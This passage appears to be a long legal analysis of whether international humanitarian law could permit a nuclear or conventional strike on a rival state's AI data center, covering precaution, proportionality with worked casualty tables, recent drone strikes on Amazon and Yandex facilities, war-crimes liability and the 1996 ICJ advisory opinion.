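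The duty of precaution is a firmer basis for requiring non-nuclear means. Sagan and Weiner argue in *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy* (2021) that this duty already obliges the United States to use conventional weapons, or the lowest-yield nuclear weapons that would be effective, against lawful targets. Their argument fits Article 57 well, because an attacker that picks the more destructive of two effective weapons has not minimized civilian harm.

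It is hard to decide how effective the non-nuclear alternative must be. A cautious planner who wanted the highest chance of destroying the target would always choose the bigger weapon, and the duty would have no effect. The duty must therefore sometimes require an attacker to accept a somewhat lower chance of success. Sagan (2023) words the principle more broadly, to cover any target that conventional weapons could destroy or neutralize. This wording suits data centers, because an army cannot use a data center that has no power, even if every chip survives.

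American planners have followed part of this approach. In the 1997 Global Guardian exercise, senior officials picked a lawful target for a limited nuclear attack, and Strategic Command planners recommended a particular warhead and delivery vehicle to reduce civilian harm. General Robert Kehler, who led the command from 2011 to 2013, later wrote that planners had looked for opportunities to achieve the intended effect with conventional weapons. Dill and Sagan attribute both steps to the law. But Kehler did not say planners had to use a conventional weapon whenever one would work, and the plans are secret.

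### Reliability, speed and air defenses

State A might reply that failure would be too dangerous to risk. Suppose a conventional attack has a 70% chance of disabling the campus and a nuclear attack has a 95% chance. If the first conventional attack failed, A could try again. With two independent attempts, its chance of success would be 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because B would strengthen its defenses after the first, and the remaining gap could matter if failure would be disastrous. But A would still have to consider a second conventional attack before ruling out conventional weapons.

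The argument from speed is weaker, because speed depends more on the missile than on the warhead, and ballistic missiles can carry conventional explosives. B might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, which is a reason for caution but not for using a nuclear warhead instead. Such speed is also usually unnecessary while a model is still training. A's claim of urgency would be more convincing if B were about to use a finished model in an attack.

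Air defenses give A a better argument. A large campus might take dozens of conventional missiles to disable, and B might shoot most of them down, whereas a single nuclear warhead could be enough. However, the nuclear missile would have to get through the same defenses, and A would need evidence of how well they work before concluding that its conventional weapons would fail. Lewis and Sagan also reject economy of force as a reason to use nuclear weapons, because greater accuracy has made explosive power less valuable.

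Lewis and Sagan acknowledge that their rule might require much more spending on conventional arms, encourage states to develop lower-yield nuclear weapons, or make escalation more likely in a crisis. Dill and Sagan interviewed nine former American officials and others involved in nuclear planning, and found deep concern that applying the law rigorously would weaken deterrence, even among people who accept that the law applies. Dill and Sagan reply that threats are more credible when their legality is less in doubt.

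Deterrence can occasionally affect whether the law requires A to use non-nuclear means. If B had already used nuclear weapons, Sagan and Weiner would let A count preventing further nuclear attacks as a military advantage, and a conventional response might not prevent them. But A cannot rely on this reasoning if B has only built an AI campus.

### What small warheads did in 2026

The attacks of 2026 provide some of the first evidence of how much force it takes to disable a data center. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Emirates with Shahed 136 drones, which usually carry about 50 kg of explosive. Amazon reported that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that firefighting caused water damage in some places. A 5-kiloton nuclear warhead releases roughly 100,000 times as much energy as one drone's explosive.

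On September 15, more than six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore data and other resources held only in one of its three "availability zones" in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An availability zone is a cluster of one or more buildings, kept apart from other clusters so that one accident does not stop them all. Amazon's whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. The damage there affected several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

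The attacks on Russia are more relevant to AI because they hit a site with Yandex supercomputers. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three of them in four days. ABC News reported lasting disruption to banking, ride-hailing and AI chatbots and said most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. It described data centers as even softer targets than oil refineries, because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. It was unclear why the air defenses near the Yandex sites had failed.

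These cases do not show exactly what one small warhead can do. SMEX notes that further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's Bahrain facilities in March and April. Amazon may also have had other reasons to rebuild slowly in a war zone. The Russian repair times are forecasts from the first two weeks, and the owners have said little about the damage. State B's campus would also be far larger than a typical data center and might have better defenses.

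Even so, a government that says only a nuclear warhead would work will now find that claim hard to justify. Backups give A no reason to prefer the nuclear weapon. Most of Amazon's affected customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, and B's army might do the same after a conventional strike. But it could also do so after a nuclear strike, because its backups would be somewhere else. UNIDIR thinks that lawyers should disregard backups when they assess the military advantage of destroying a data center.

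A nuclear explosion would destroy the chips permanently, whereas a drone strike might leave many of them intact. That difference matters only if A has a military need for permanent destruction. If both sides expect the war to last a few months, a six-month outage is about as useful to A as destroying the chips for good. Setting back B's AI industry for a decade would not be a military need.

### A data center deep underground

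State A's case would be strongest if the data center were too deep for conventional weapons to reach. Underground data centers may become more common. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering them. Suppose B's army runs its targeting software inside a remote mountain, with no civilian customers and no town nearby. Lewis and Sagan recognize that some buried targets may require a high-yield nuclear explosion, which sends a shock wave through the ground, though they note considerable debate about what conventional weapons can do.

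A would still have to prove that it had found the right site and that B's army was using it. It would then have to show that no available non-nuclear means could neutralize the site for long enough to bring a similar advantage. This would be harder to show for a data center than for a bunker full of documents, since a data center needs electricity, communications and cooling. Lewis and Sagan point out that exploiting a buried site's other vulnerabilities may be more reliable than trying to crush it. They add that some sites may be too deep for any weapon, so A would also have to show that the nuclear warhead would work, and then use the lowest effective yield.

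If the site is deeply buried, A can argue more easily that it had no conventional alternative, but the nuclear explosion would also be more dangerous. To crush a buried site, A would have to explode the warhead at or near the ground, where it produces the most fallout, and deeper sites generally require higher yields. A could therefore prove that no conventional weapon would work and still fail the test for indiscriminate attacks. It would have a realistic chance of passing both tests only if the site was far from any town, including towns downwind.

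### The defender's duty to separate military and civilian computing

State B must also protect its civilians from attacks. Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, it must, to the maximum extent feasible, try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Customary law imposes a similar duty.

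Just Security suggests three ways to apply this to data centers. B could keep its army out of data centers that serve civilians. South Korea built a separate center for its defense data, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. If B's army needs a commercial provider, it could use separate buildings or self-contained modules. If that is not feasible, B could keep military work away from systems that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

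This duty, too, extends only to what is feasible. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centers could not provide alone. B could say the same, and this is a serious reason to rent computing from a large company. But it does not show that the army's work has to run on the same machines as a hospital's.

Some of these choices are hard to change once a war starts. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face. B cannot move its campus farther from the town, but it could have chosen a more isolated campus for its army before signing the contract.

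B can also reduce the harm by letting civilian services keep copies of their data elsewhere. According to ABC News, Ukraine has stored critical data in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage from Russia's attacks, while Russia requires companies to store all data within the country. If B learned that A intended to use nuclear weapons, it might have to do more to protect the town. Boothby writes that such evidence would affect which precautions B must consider, and these could include shelters and evacuation plans.

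Even if B ignored all this and mixed its army's work with everyone else's, A would still owe every feasible precaution to the people on the campus and in the town. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations of Article 51 do not release the other from its duties toward civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. Those violations include using civilians as shields. If deliberate shielding does not release an attacker from these duties, the lesser failure to separate computer systems should not either.

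B's failure to separate military from civilian work can still change what is feasible for A. If military jobs run in every hall, A cannot attack one hall and spare the rest. But mixing the work does not make the campus harder to disable with conventional weapons, so it gives A no reason to use a nuclear one.

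## How is civilian harm weighed against military advantage?

A strike that passes every earlier test is still unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. For State A's strike, the answer depends heavily on the size of the warhead and on whether State B's army could continue its work elsewhere. In the worked example below, a 5-kiloton strike in the middle of a war might barely satisfy the rule, but a 100-kiloton strike probably would not. A's fear of what B's AI may become does almost nothing to justify either strike.

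### The terms of the rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which is also customary law, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, taken together, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could know beforehand. If A reasonably expected 200 deaths, the strike does not become unlawful because a freak wind caused 2,000, but a strike expected to kill 2,000 people was unlawful if that toll would have been excessive, even if most of them survived. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. A therefore gains no legal advantage by avoiding inquiries about who lives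 near the campus.

Only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* quotes the official commentary on the Protocol, under which the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close" and attackers should disregard gains that would appear only in the long term. A does not have to quantify its advantage, but it has to be able to say what the advantage is.

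An attacker may weigh civilian harm against military advantage for an operation as a whole. If A destroyed the campus to blind B's artillery during an amphibious landing, it could count how the strike helped the landing, but it would then have to count the civilian harm from the whole landing.

No treaty defines when civilian harm is "excessive" in relation to military advantage. Military advantage has no accepted scale, and it could not be measured in the same units as dead civilians or ruined houses. A decision-maker has to weigh the harm and the advantage in good faith and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would go ahead, not simply compare the numbers of dead civilians and dead soldiers. A large enough advantage can make even great harm lawful, while a few deaths can be excessive for a modest one.

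*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* adds that the advantage of a nuclear attack may well be very large. This is plausible for a target such as an enemy's missile force. But the advantage comes from destroying the target, and A's choice of a nuclear warhead does not make the campus more important to B's army.

### People and property

The civilian harm to be weighed includes harm to the 40,000 people in the town and to the 500 workers on the campus, who do not become combatants by maintaining servers for an army.

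Deaths from radiation count as civilian harm even if they come much later. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* concludes that an attacker using conventional weapons against a store of nuclear weapons must include the harm it expects from the spread of contamination. The words "concrete and direct" qualify only the military advantage. The attacker must therefore count cancer deaths that it should expect to occur 20 years later, but it generally cannot count military gains that distant.

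A can roughly estimate later cancer deaths. Radiation-protection bodies commonly assume that each sievert of dose (the unit for radiation's effect on the body) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. If fallout exposed 4,000 people to an average of 1 sievert, A would expect 4,000 × 1 × 0.05, or 200, later deaths. Higher doses kill sooner, and about 4 sieverts over a short time kills roughly half of untreated people.

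The count also includes damage to homes, farmland and any other civilian object. It does not include fear, worry, stress, irritation or inconvenience. If fear counted, almost no attack near a town would be lawful, though excluding it may seem harsh when the weapon is nuclear.

The dispute over the civilian parts of a shared building also applies to servers that B's army does not use. The Red Cross would count damage to them as civilian harm, at least where A could identify servers that serve only civilians, but the United States and Israel would not. Just Security explains that the American and Israeli view covers objects that an attacker cannot divide, and that opinions differ about spread-out targets, such as a military base with civilian buildings on it. Each server hall on a campus is a separate object, so if B's army used only one hall, A would have a weak argument for ignoring the destruction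 of the others.

### Harm from lost services

Some of the harm would reach people far from the explosion who depend on the servers. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* and Just Security agree that such indirect harm counts if the attacker should foresee it and it ends in death, injury or physical damage. Just Security gives the loss of critical medical services as an example. Trouble with online banking would not count unless it led to something like severe hunger.

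Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex in October 2026 illustrate this distinction. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers, and the outages reached at least six countries. The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) reported that for many Russians the outages mostly meant temporary inconvenience and changes of routine. People could not call taxis, order deliveries or check their email, but none of these disruptions counts by itself as civilian harm to be weighed against military advantage.

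The payment failures were more serious. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a user who kept all their money with Yandex Pay and had none left for food. Yandex partially restored the service by October 13, five days after the first strike, according to Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026). Someone with no other money could go hungry in five days, but most people can borrow or use another bank. An attacker that expected the outage to last months and cover every bank in the country would have to expect serious hunger and include it in the civilian harm being weighed.

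Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupted Russian court operations* (2026) reports that commercial courts in several regions also could not hold online hearings, record proceedings or process documents. They postponed or interrupted dozens of hearings between October 8 and 14, and two days later case files still would not open. This harms the people whose cases are waiting, but on the narrower readings of the rule it does not count, because it injures nobody and breaks nothing outside the data center.

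The clearest candidate for indirect harm was the failure of systems that warn people with diabetes when their blood sugar is dangerously high or low, described in The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026). Low blood sugar can lead to coma or death. Parents could no longer follow a child's readings remotely, and according to the article, missing data can also stop automated insulin pumps from working. One manufacturer told patients to use ordinary glucose meters until the service returned. The article reports no deaths, possibly because patients could use these meters. Any coma or death that an attacker should have expected would count in full.

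An attacker does not need a customer list to know that a large commercial cloud probably has medical users, and there has been a well-publicized example since October 2026. This weakens any claim that the attacker could not have known a taxi company's cloud supported insulin pumps, although Just Security accepts that operators' secrecy about what they host makes indirect harm hard to foresee. State A has even less excuse, because it already knows that hospitals depend on B's campus.

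The Yandex outages also reached Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. The proportionality rule protects civilians of any nationality, so if a clinic in a neutral country ran its systems on B's campus, A would also have to count harm to the clinic's patients.

### Are lost data and lost function "damage"?

A nuclear explosion would destroy a data center's storage drives and the data on them. Everyone agrees that a drive is an object under the law of armed conflict, but there is disagreement over whether losing a hospital's only set of patient records counts as civilian harm beyond the loss of the drive.

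The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, a restatement of the law on cyber warfare by a group of experts, took the narrow view that data is not an object. Most of the experts relied on a Red Cross commentary that describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, argues that data is an object because someone can alter or destroy it. He would interpret "object" in light of present-day conditions and the treaty's purpose of protecting civilians. He sides with a minority of the *Tallinn* experts, who pointed out that the narrow view leaves the deletion of valuable civilian records outside the targeting rules. The majority replied that this was an argument about what the law ought to be.

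Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that only 11 states had addressed whether data is an object. Seven say it is, two (Israel and Denmark) say it is not, and two want further study. To show how this affects proportionality, Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that starts fires in a data center. The attacker must count damage to the building, the servers and the network in either case, but counts the loss of civilian data and applications only if data is an object.

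On the narrow view, the customer data that Yandex lost would have no weight of its own. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that by November 10 engineers had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in Yandex Cloud. They could not restore the remaining 2.84%, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, because critical equipment was damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform.

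Mačák's reading seems better suited to a rule meant to protect civilians, but seven governments are little evidence of custom. For A, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If a patient dies because a hospital lost her allergy record, her death counts under both views. The dispute matters for losses that cause no physical harm, such as tax records, company files or the only copy of a family's photographs.

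Loss of function raises a similar problem. The Russian courts' computers were undamaged but could not do their work. Just Security calls it unsettled whether such a loss ever counts as civilian harm without physical consequences. Governments have mostly addressed the related question of whether a cyber operation that merely disables a system is an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic count 12 states that take a broad view and six that require physical effects. France says it is enough that equipment no longer provides its service, even temporarily, whereas Israel counts a loss of function only when it results from physical damage or contributes to such damage. A state with France's view would find it awkward to disregard the loss of a hospital system just because a warhead, rather than malware, disabled it.

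### Backups, copied models and other sites

The military advantage of a strike depends on what the enemy can no longer do afterward. Losing highly advanced chips may seriously disrupt an army's operations, as Just Security notes, but losing one of several copies of its data has little effect. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* says lawyers should disregard backups. That might make sense when deciding whether a data center is a military objective, but when weighing the advantage against civilian harm, it would count an advantage the attacker knew it would not gain.

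The campus's 30% military share comes to about 300 megawatts. Suppose B has other AI campuses that draw 3,000 megawatts in total. B's army could use a tenth of that computing instead and resume work once it had moved its programs, perhaps in two weeks. Civilian customers at those campuses would then lose the computing the army took. Although B would displace them, A could foresee this and should include any deaths or injuries likely to follow in the civilian harm it weighs.

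Bombing the campus would not destroy a finished model if B had stored a copy elsewhere. A training run is only slightly more vulnerable, because developers regularly save partly trained models. B could resume from the last saved version, though it would lose the work done since then and the use of the chips. A can therefore count as military advantage only the time B's army spends without enough computing power, not the destruction of the model.

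Backups also reduce the civilian harm, though not always to the same extent. Yandex customers who used its backup tools lost no data. An army is more likely than a small clinic to have paid for a second site, so an attack may do the most harm to the customers who matter least to the war.

Repeated strikes also use up spare capacity. Yandex had prepared to lose one data center, but after the third strike its cloud platform was in emergency mode, and an analyst quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* called the loss of spare capacity "a very bad sign". The first strike on such a network may bring little military advantage and do little harm, while a later one can bring much more advantage but also hit civilians whose services have nowhere left to move. When attacking the third campus, A could not reuse its estimate for the first.

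Some of the equipment can survive a drone strike. Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers to a new location after the attacks, and by December 2 it had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). A campus inside the zone of severe blast damage from a nuclear explosion could not recover this way. B's delay would be longer, and any civilian data without a second copy would be permanently lost.

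### Uncertainty and feared catastrophes

A may be unsure whether the strike will work, which is an ordinary uncertainty. A can give less weight to an attack with a 70% chance of disabling the campus than to one with a 95% chance. Uncertainty about whether there is anything to gain is different, because nobody knows what B's next model will be able to do or whether B's army will use it.

*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* says that an attacker does not need to be absolutely certain of a military advantage, but that a mere possibility of one should not be weighed against civilian harm. For a nuclear attack, the chapter would in practice require "something close to certainty". On this approach, a 10% chance of a military gain counts as zero rather than as a tenth of that gain.

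People who worry about catastrophic risk often reason differently, by multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. Suppose A's analysts think there is a 1% chance that B's next model will cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, more than twice the town's population. On those figures, almost any strike that prevented the disaster would look proportionate.

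The rule does not allow this calculation. Nobody can check the 1% figure, and an analyst who used 0.01% would reach the opposite conclusion. B could also make the same calculation about A's campuses. If the feared disaster is that B's engineers will lose control of their own system, preventing it may not count as a military advantage, because it would save lives without weakening B's armed forces. A also assumes that the strike would prevent the disaster, but B might resume training elsewhere within months.

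A would have to consider a small but real chance that its strike might cause a meltdown at a nearby reactor, but not a small chance that B's AI might kill millions. One could reasonably object that this is inconsistent. However, the treaty deliberately requires only the advantage to be concrete and direct. Engineers can also estimate the risk to a damaged reactor from physics and experience, but they have no comparable basis for estimating the risk from an AI system that does not exist yet. Someone who thinks AI is an extreme danger may still conclude that the treaty's rule is a bad one for this case, which would be a reason for states to negotiate a different one.

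Better evidence would change the answer. If A learned that B's army was going to use a finished model the following week to disable A's air defenses, preventing that operation would be a concrete military advantage. A could weigh that advantage against the expected civilian harm, but could not add the benefit of preventing any greater harm the model might cause later.

A also could not count as military advantage the hope that a nuclear explosion would shock B into making peace. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* rejects the argument that ending a war early can by itself justify a nuclear attack that the rules on distinction would forbid.

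### The invented strike at 5 and 100 kilotons

To apply the rule to A's strike, we need figures for harm and advantage. The ones below are assumptions chosen to make the comparison clear, and a real attacker would have to replace them with evidence:

- A and B are at war. B's army uses its 30% of the campus every day to find artillery targets, and its jobs run in every hall.
- A strikes at night, when 200 of the 500 workers are on site. All of them die.
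- The warhead explodes just high enough to produce negligible local fallout.
- Of the town's 40,000 people, 4,000 live in the half-kilometer nearest the campus.
- At 5 kilotons, flying glass injures 300 people in the town and kills nobody.
- At 100 kilotons, the explosion kills 5% of the people in the nearest half-kilometer and injures 45% of them. It injures a quarter of the people farther away. (Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used these rates in 1979 for similar blast pressures.)
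- The loss of hospital systems and electricity kills 20 patients in either case.
- B's army cannot replace the computing for six months. This is the longest delivery time for new equipment given in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

| | 5 kilotons | 100 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the campus | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths in the town from the explosion | 0 | 200 |
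| Deaths from lost services | 20 | 20 |
| **Total deaths** | **220** | **420** |
| Injuries | 300 | 10,800 |
| Delay to B's targeting program | 6 months | 6 months |

The figures for 100 kilotons are probably too low. They leave out burns and spreading fires, and an explosion in the air sends damaging blast somewhat farther than one on the ground.

A can make a respectable case for a 5-kiloton strike. Its soldiers are under artillery fire every day, and six months of slower, less accurate fire from B could save many of them. But the strike would kill 220 civilians, and B's army would still have its guns and could go back to using human analysts to find targets. Reasonable commanders could disagree. A would need good evidence of how much the AI had improved B's artillery, because a small improvement would not justify killing 220 civilians.

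The 100-kiloton strike would cause the same six-month delay, with nearly twice as many deaths and 36 times as many injuries. It would also destroy many of the homes nearest the campus. The proportionality rule compares total harm with total advantage, so the lack of any extra gain does not by itself make the larger strike disproportionate. Choosing a bigger warhead than the job needs instead breaches the duty of precaution. But the strike is probably still excessive, because it would kill or injure more than 11,000 civilians to make artillery temporarily worse.

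### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of this table changes only one assumption. The verdicts concern only proportionality, and they are judgments rather than calculations because the rule has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

| Change | 5 kilotons | 100 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | Arguable | Probably excessive |
| The army can resume its work elsewhere in two weeks | Probably excessive | Excessive |
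| The army only trains an experimental model there | Excessive | Excessive |
| The warhead explodes at ground level, upwind of the town | Probably excessive | Excessive |
| Hospitals have no backup systems, and A knows it | Probably excessive | Excessive |
| Civilian servers count as harm | Arguable | Probably excessive |
| The computing is lost for three years | Arguable | Probably excessive |
| The town is 30 km away | Arguable | Arguable |
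| The campus guides missiles that kill 1,000 people a week | Probably lawful | Arguable |

Backups would make the civilian harm from a 5-kiloton strike excessive, because they would cut the military advantage from about 26 weeks to two while leaving the harm almost the same. If the data center ran an experimental model instead of targeting work, A would have no near-certain gain to weigh against the harm, so even the 200 deaths on the campus would be excessive.

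Suppose a 5-kiloton warhead explodes at ground level and fallout reaches the nearest 4,000 people, most of whom find shelter quickly, keeping the average dose to 1 sievert. The 200 later cancer deaths would raise the total from 220 to 420, as many as the larger warhead causes in the original example. People who did not find shelter in time could die within weeks. Such a strike might well be indiscriminate anyway, in which case it would be unlawful whatever its military advantage.

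Suppose the hospitals have no backups, and 300 patients die instead of 20. If A had made a serious effort to find out whether they had backups, and had good reason to believe that they could switch to other systems, it would not have to count deaths it could not foresee.

Counting the civilian servers would add billions of dollars in damage but would probably not change either verdict, because the deaths already dominate the comparison. The disagreement between the United States and the Red Cross matters much more when an attack kills nobody. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the first Yandex strike injured no one, and Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) reports that the second injured no employees. If those sites were military objectives, almost all the harm left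 to weigh was damage to equipment, data and services, so the choice between the two views could determine whether the strikes were proportionate.

A longer delay helps A less than one might expect. Three years without the campus is worth more than six months only if the war is likely to last that long, and the later part of the delay is the kind of distant advantage that would not count under the commentary.

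A remote site would help A more than any of these changes except the last, because it removes nearly all the extra harm that the larger warhead would cause. If the campus guides missiles that are killing 1,000 of A's people every week, and no other site can take over, stopping them is a large and immediate military advantage. The 5-kiloton strike would then probably be proportionate, and even the larger one would be open to argument. Strategists usually discuss a very different case, in which a rival is ahead in AI but has not yet attacked anyone.

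### When a disproportionate attack is a war crime

A person who orders a disproportionate strike does not always commit a crime. The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a higher threshold for criminal liability. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm, or widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated".

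The word "clearly" protects commanders who misjudge a close case. "Overall" lets them count foreseeable advantages that appear at another time or place. The Court's Elements of Crimes, which judges use to interpret the Statute, also require that the accused personally judged the expected harm to be excessive. Prosecutors would have to prove this from the information the accused had.

In the invented example, an order for the 5-kiloton strike would not be a war crime under this article, because the strike's legality is arguable. An order for the 100-kiloton strike might be. The case would be much easier to prove if A's leader had read a report that B's army could move its work in two weeks and that the wind was blowing toward the town. An older offense in Additional Protocol I covers anyone who knowingly launches an indiscriminate attack that will cause excessive civilian harm, and its definition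 does not include the word "clearly". Among the nuclear-armed states, this offense applies most plainly to China, North Korea and Russia, which joined the Protocol without excluding nuclear weapons.

The closest precedent is a set of arrest warrants that the International Criminal Court issued in 2024 for four senior Russian officials and commanders, including former defense minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where a power installation might have been a military objective. This suggests that the Court is willing to apply the rule against excessive civilian harm to infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share, and to harm that comes largely from lost services. But a conviction requires much stronger proof than "reasonable grounds."

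Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France and the United Kingdom have joined the Statute. The Court can still try other countries' nationals for crimes committed on the territory of a member, or of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, which is the basis for its cases against the Russian officials. An American or Chinese commander who ordered a strike on a data center in Germany or Brazil could therefore face charges. If the United States or China struck the other, the Court could not prosecute unless the attacked country accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council, where both have a veto, referred the case. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts the Stargate campus, is also not a member.

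When France ratified the Rome Statute, it declared that Article 8 concerns only conventional weapons. The United Kingdom referred to its earlier statements on other treaties, including Additional Protocol I. New Zealand declared that limiting the article to conventional weapons would contradict humanitarian law. The Statute does not permit reservations, so judges might refuse to give effect to a declaration that removed a class of weapons from a crime. The wording of Article 8(2)(b)(iv) does not distinguish between weapons. The negotiators left nuclear weapons off the Statute's list of prohibited weapons, but a prosecutor would not need that list to charge someone with causing clearly excessive harm.

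## Do state survival or reprisal excuse an unlawful strike?

Neither state survival nor reprisal probably excuses an unlawful strike. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and some of its judges thought this left room for an exception. The more convincing reading is that a state whose survival is at stake must still obey the targeting rules. Even the judge who argued most fully for an exception limited it to a last resort against an attack, which would not cover bombing a rival's AI project. Reprisal would let a state break some rules of war to make an enemy stop breaking them. Building AI does not break the rules of war, so it gives State A no grounds for reprisal.

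### The six findings

In paragraph 105 of the 1996 Opinion, the Court answered the General Assembly's question with six findings. Fourteen judges voted on each.

| Finding | What the Court held | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No treaty or customary rule specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons. | 14–0 |
| B | No treaty or customary rule comprehensively and universally bans them "as such". | 11–3 |
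| C | A nuclear threat or strike is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and does not meet all the requirements of Article 51. | 14–0 |
| D | It should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons. | 14–0 |
| E | It would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict. But the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's very survival at stake. | 7–7 |
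| F | States must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. | 14–0 |

The judges tied on finding E, which passed because President Mohammed Bedjaoui supported it and Article 55 of the Court's Statute gives the president a casting vote. Bedjaoui (1996) pointed out in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* that the judges had not divided along geographical lines.

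Judges who voted the same way disagreed about legality. Bedjaoui believed that a state fighting for survival must still obey the law of armed conflict, while Fleischhauer (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, argued that a nuclear strike could be lawful as a last resort.

The seven opponents had even less in common. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* and *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) argue that every use of nuclear weapons is unlawful. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996) argues that some uses might well be lawful. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) insists that the Court could have decided one way or the other. Rosalyn Higgins also objected to the lack of an answer, in a dissent published with the Opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996). Judge Oda thought the Court should have refused the request from the start.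 All fourteen judges wrote individual statements, which *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* treats as a sign of how much the case mattered to them.

The judges agreed more than the tie suggests, because they had to vote on both sentences of finding E together. Shahabuddeen and Koroma accepted the first sentence apart from the word "generally", and Weeramantry wanted a stronger one. Including the seven who voted in favor, ten judges considered nuclear use at least generally unlawful. Schwebel called the first sentence imprecise but "not unreasonable".

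### How the Court arrived at its non-answer

The Court explained finding E in paragraphs 94 to 97. In paragraphs 94 and 95, it accepted neither the claim that limited nuclear strikes can be lawful nor the claim that every nuclear strike is unlawful. In paragraph 96, it cited every state's fundamental right to survival, the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years, and the exceptions that nuclear powers had attached to their promises not to use nuclear weapons. It concluded in paragraph 97 that neither the law as a whole nor the facts before it allowed a definitive answer.

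The Court did not explain how a right to survival would affect the duty to spare civilians. Higgins complained that the Court had never systematically applied the targeting rules to nuclear weapons, and that the word "generally" could refer to the number of cases, the type of weapon or an unstated exception.

### A gap in the law

On one reading, the Court found that international law does not settle the question, a finding lawyers call a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"). Judge Vereshchetin defended it by arguing that a court giving advice should describe the law as it is and not fill gaps.

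Schwebel found it "astounding" that the Court had no opinion on the age's most important question about the use of force, and wrote that it would have done better to give no advice at all. Higgins argued that judges exist to apply broad principles to hard cases and to choose between conflicting rules. She thought the law of self-defense and the law of armed conflict were developed enough for the Court to do so.

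If the law has a gap here, State A could cite Judge Guillaume's opinion. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, he argued that states remain free to act as they think fit when the law is silent. He concluded that the Court had implicitly recognized a right to use nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. His argument resembles the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Court's predecessor let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision at sea because no rule prohibited it.

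Shahabuddeen feared that readers would draw this inference. Bedjaoui rejected it because, he wrote, the judges of 1927 had dealt with a much less important question in a world with few international institutions. He added that the present Court had signalled neither permission nor prohibition, and that its inability to go further did not mean it was "leaving the door ajar" to legality.

Guillaume's conclusion also goes further than his premise. The Court held that distinction and the other fundamental rules, which would apply to State A's strike, bind every state, and it did not say that they lapse in an emergency. Uncertainty about whether a threat to a state's survival creates an exception is a poor reason to assume that one exists.

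### An exception for survival

Fleischhauer gave the fullest argument for an exception. He accepted that nuclear weapons are in many ways the negation of humanitarian law. But he argued that a total ban would put humanitarian law above the right of self-defense, when the two have equal rank and no rule establishes which prevails if a nuclear weapon is a state's only remaining defense.

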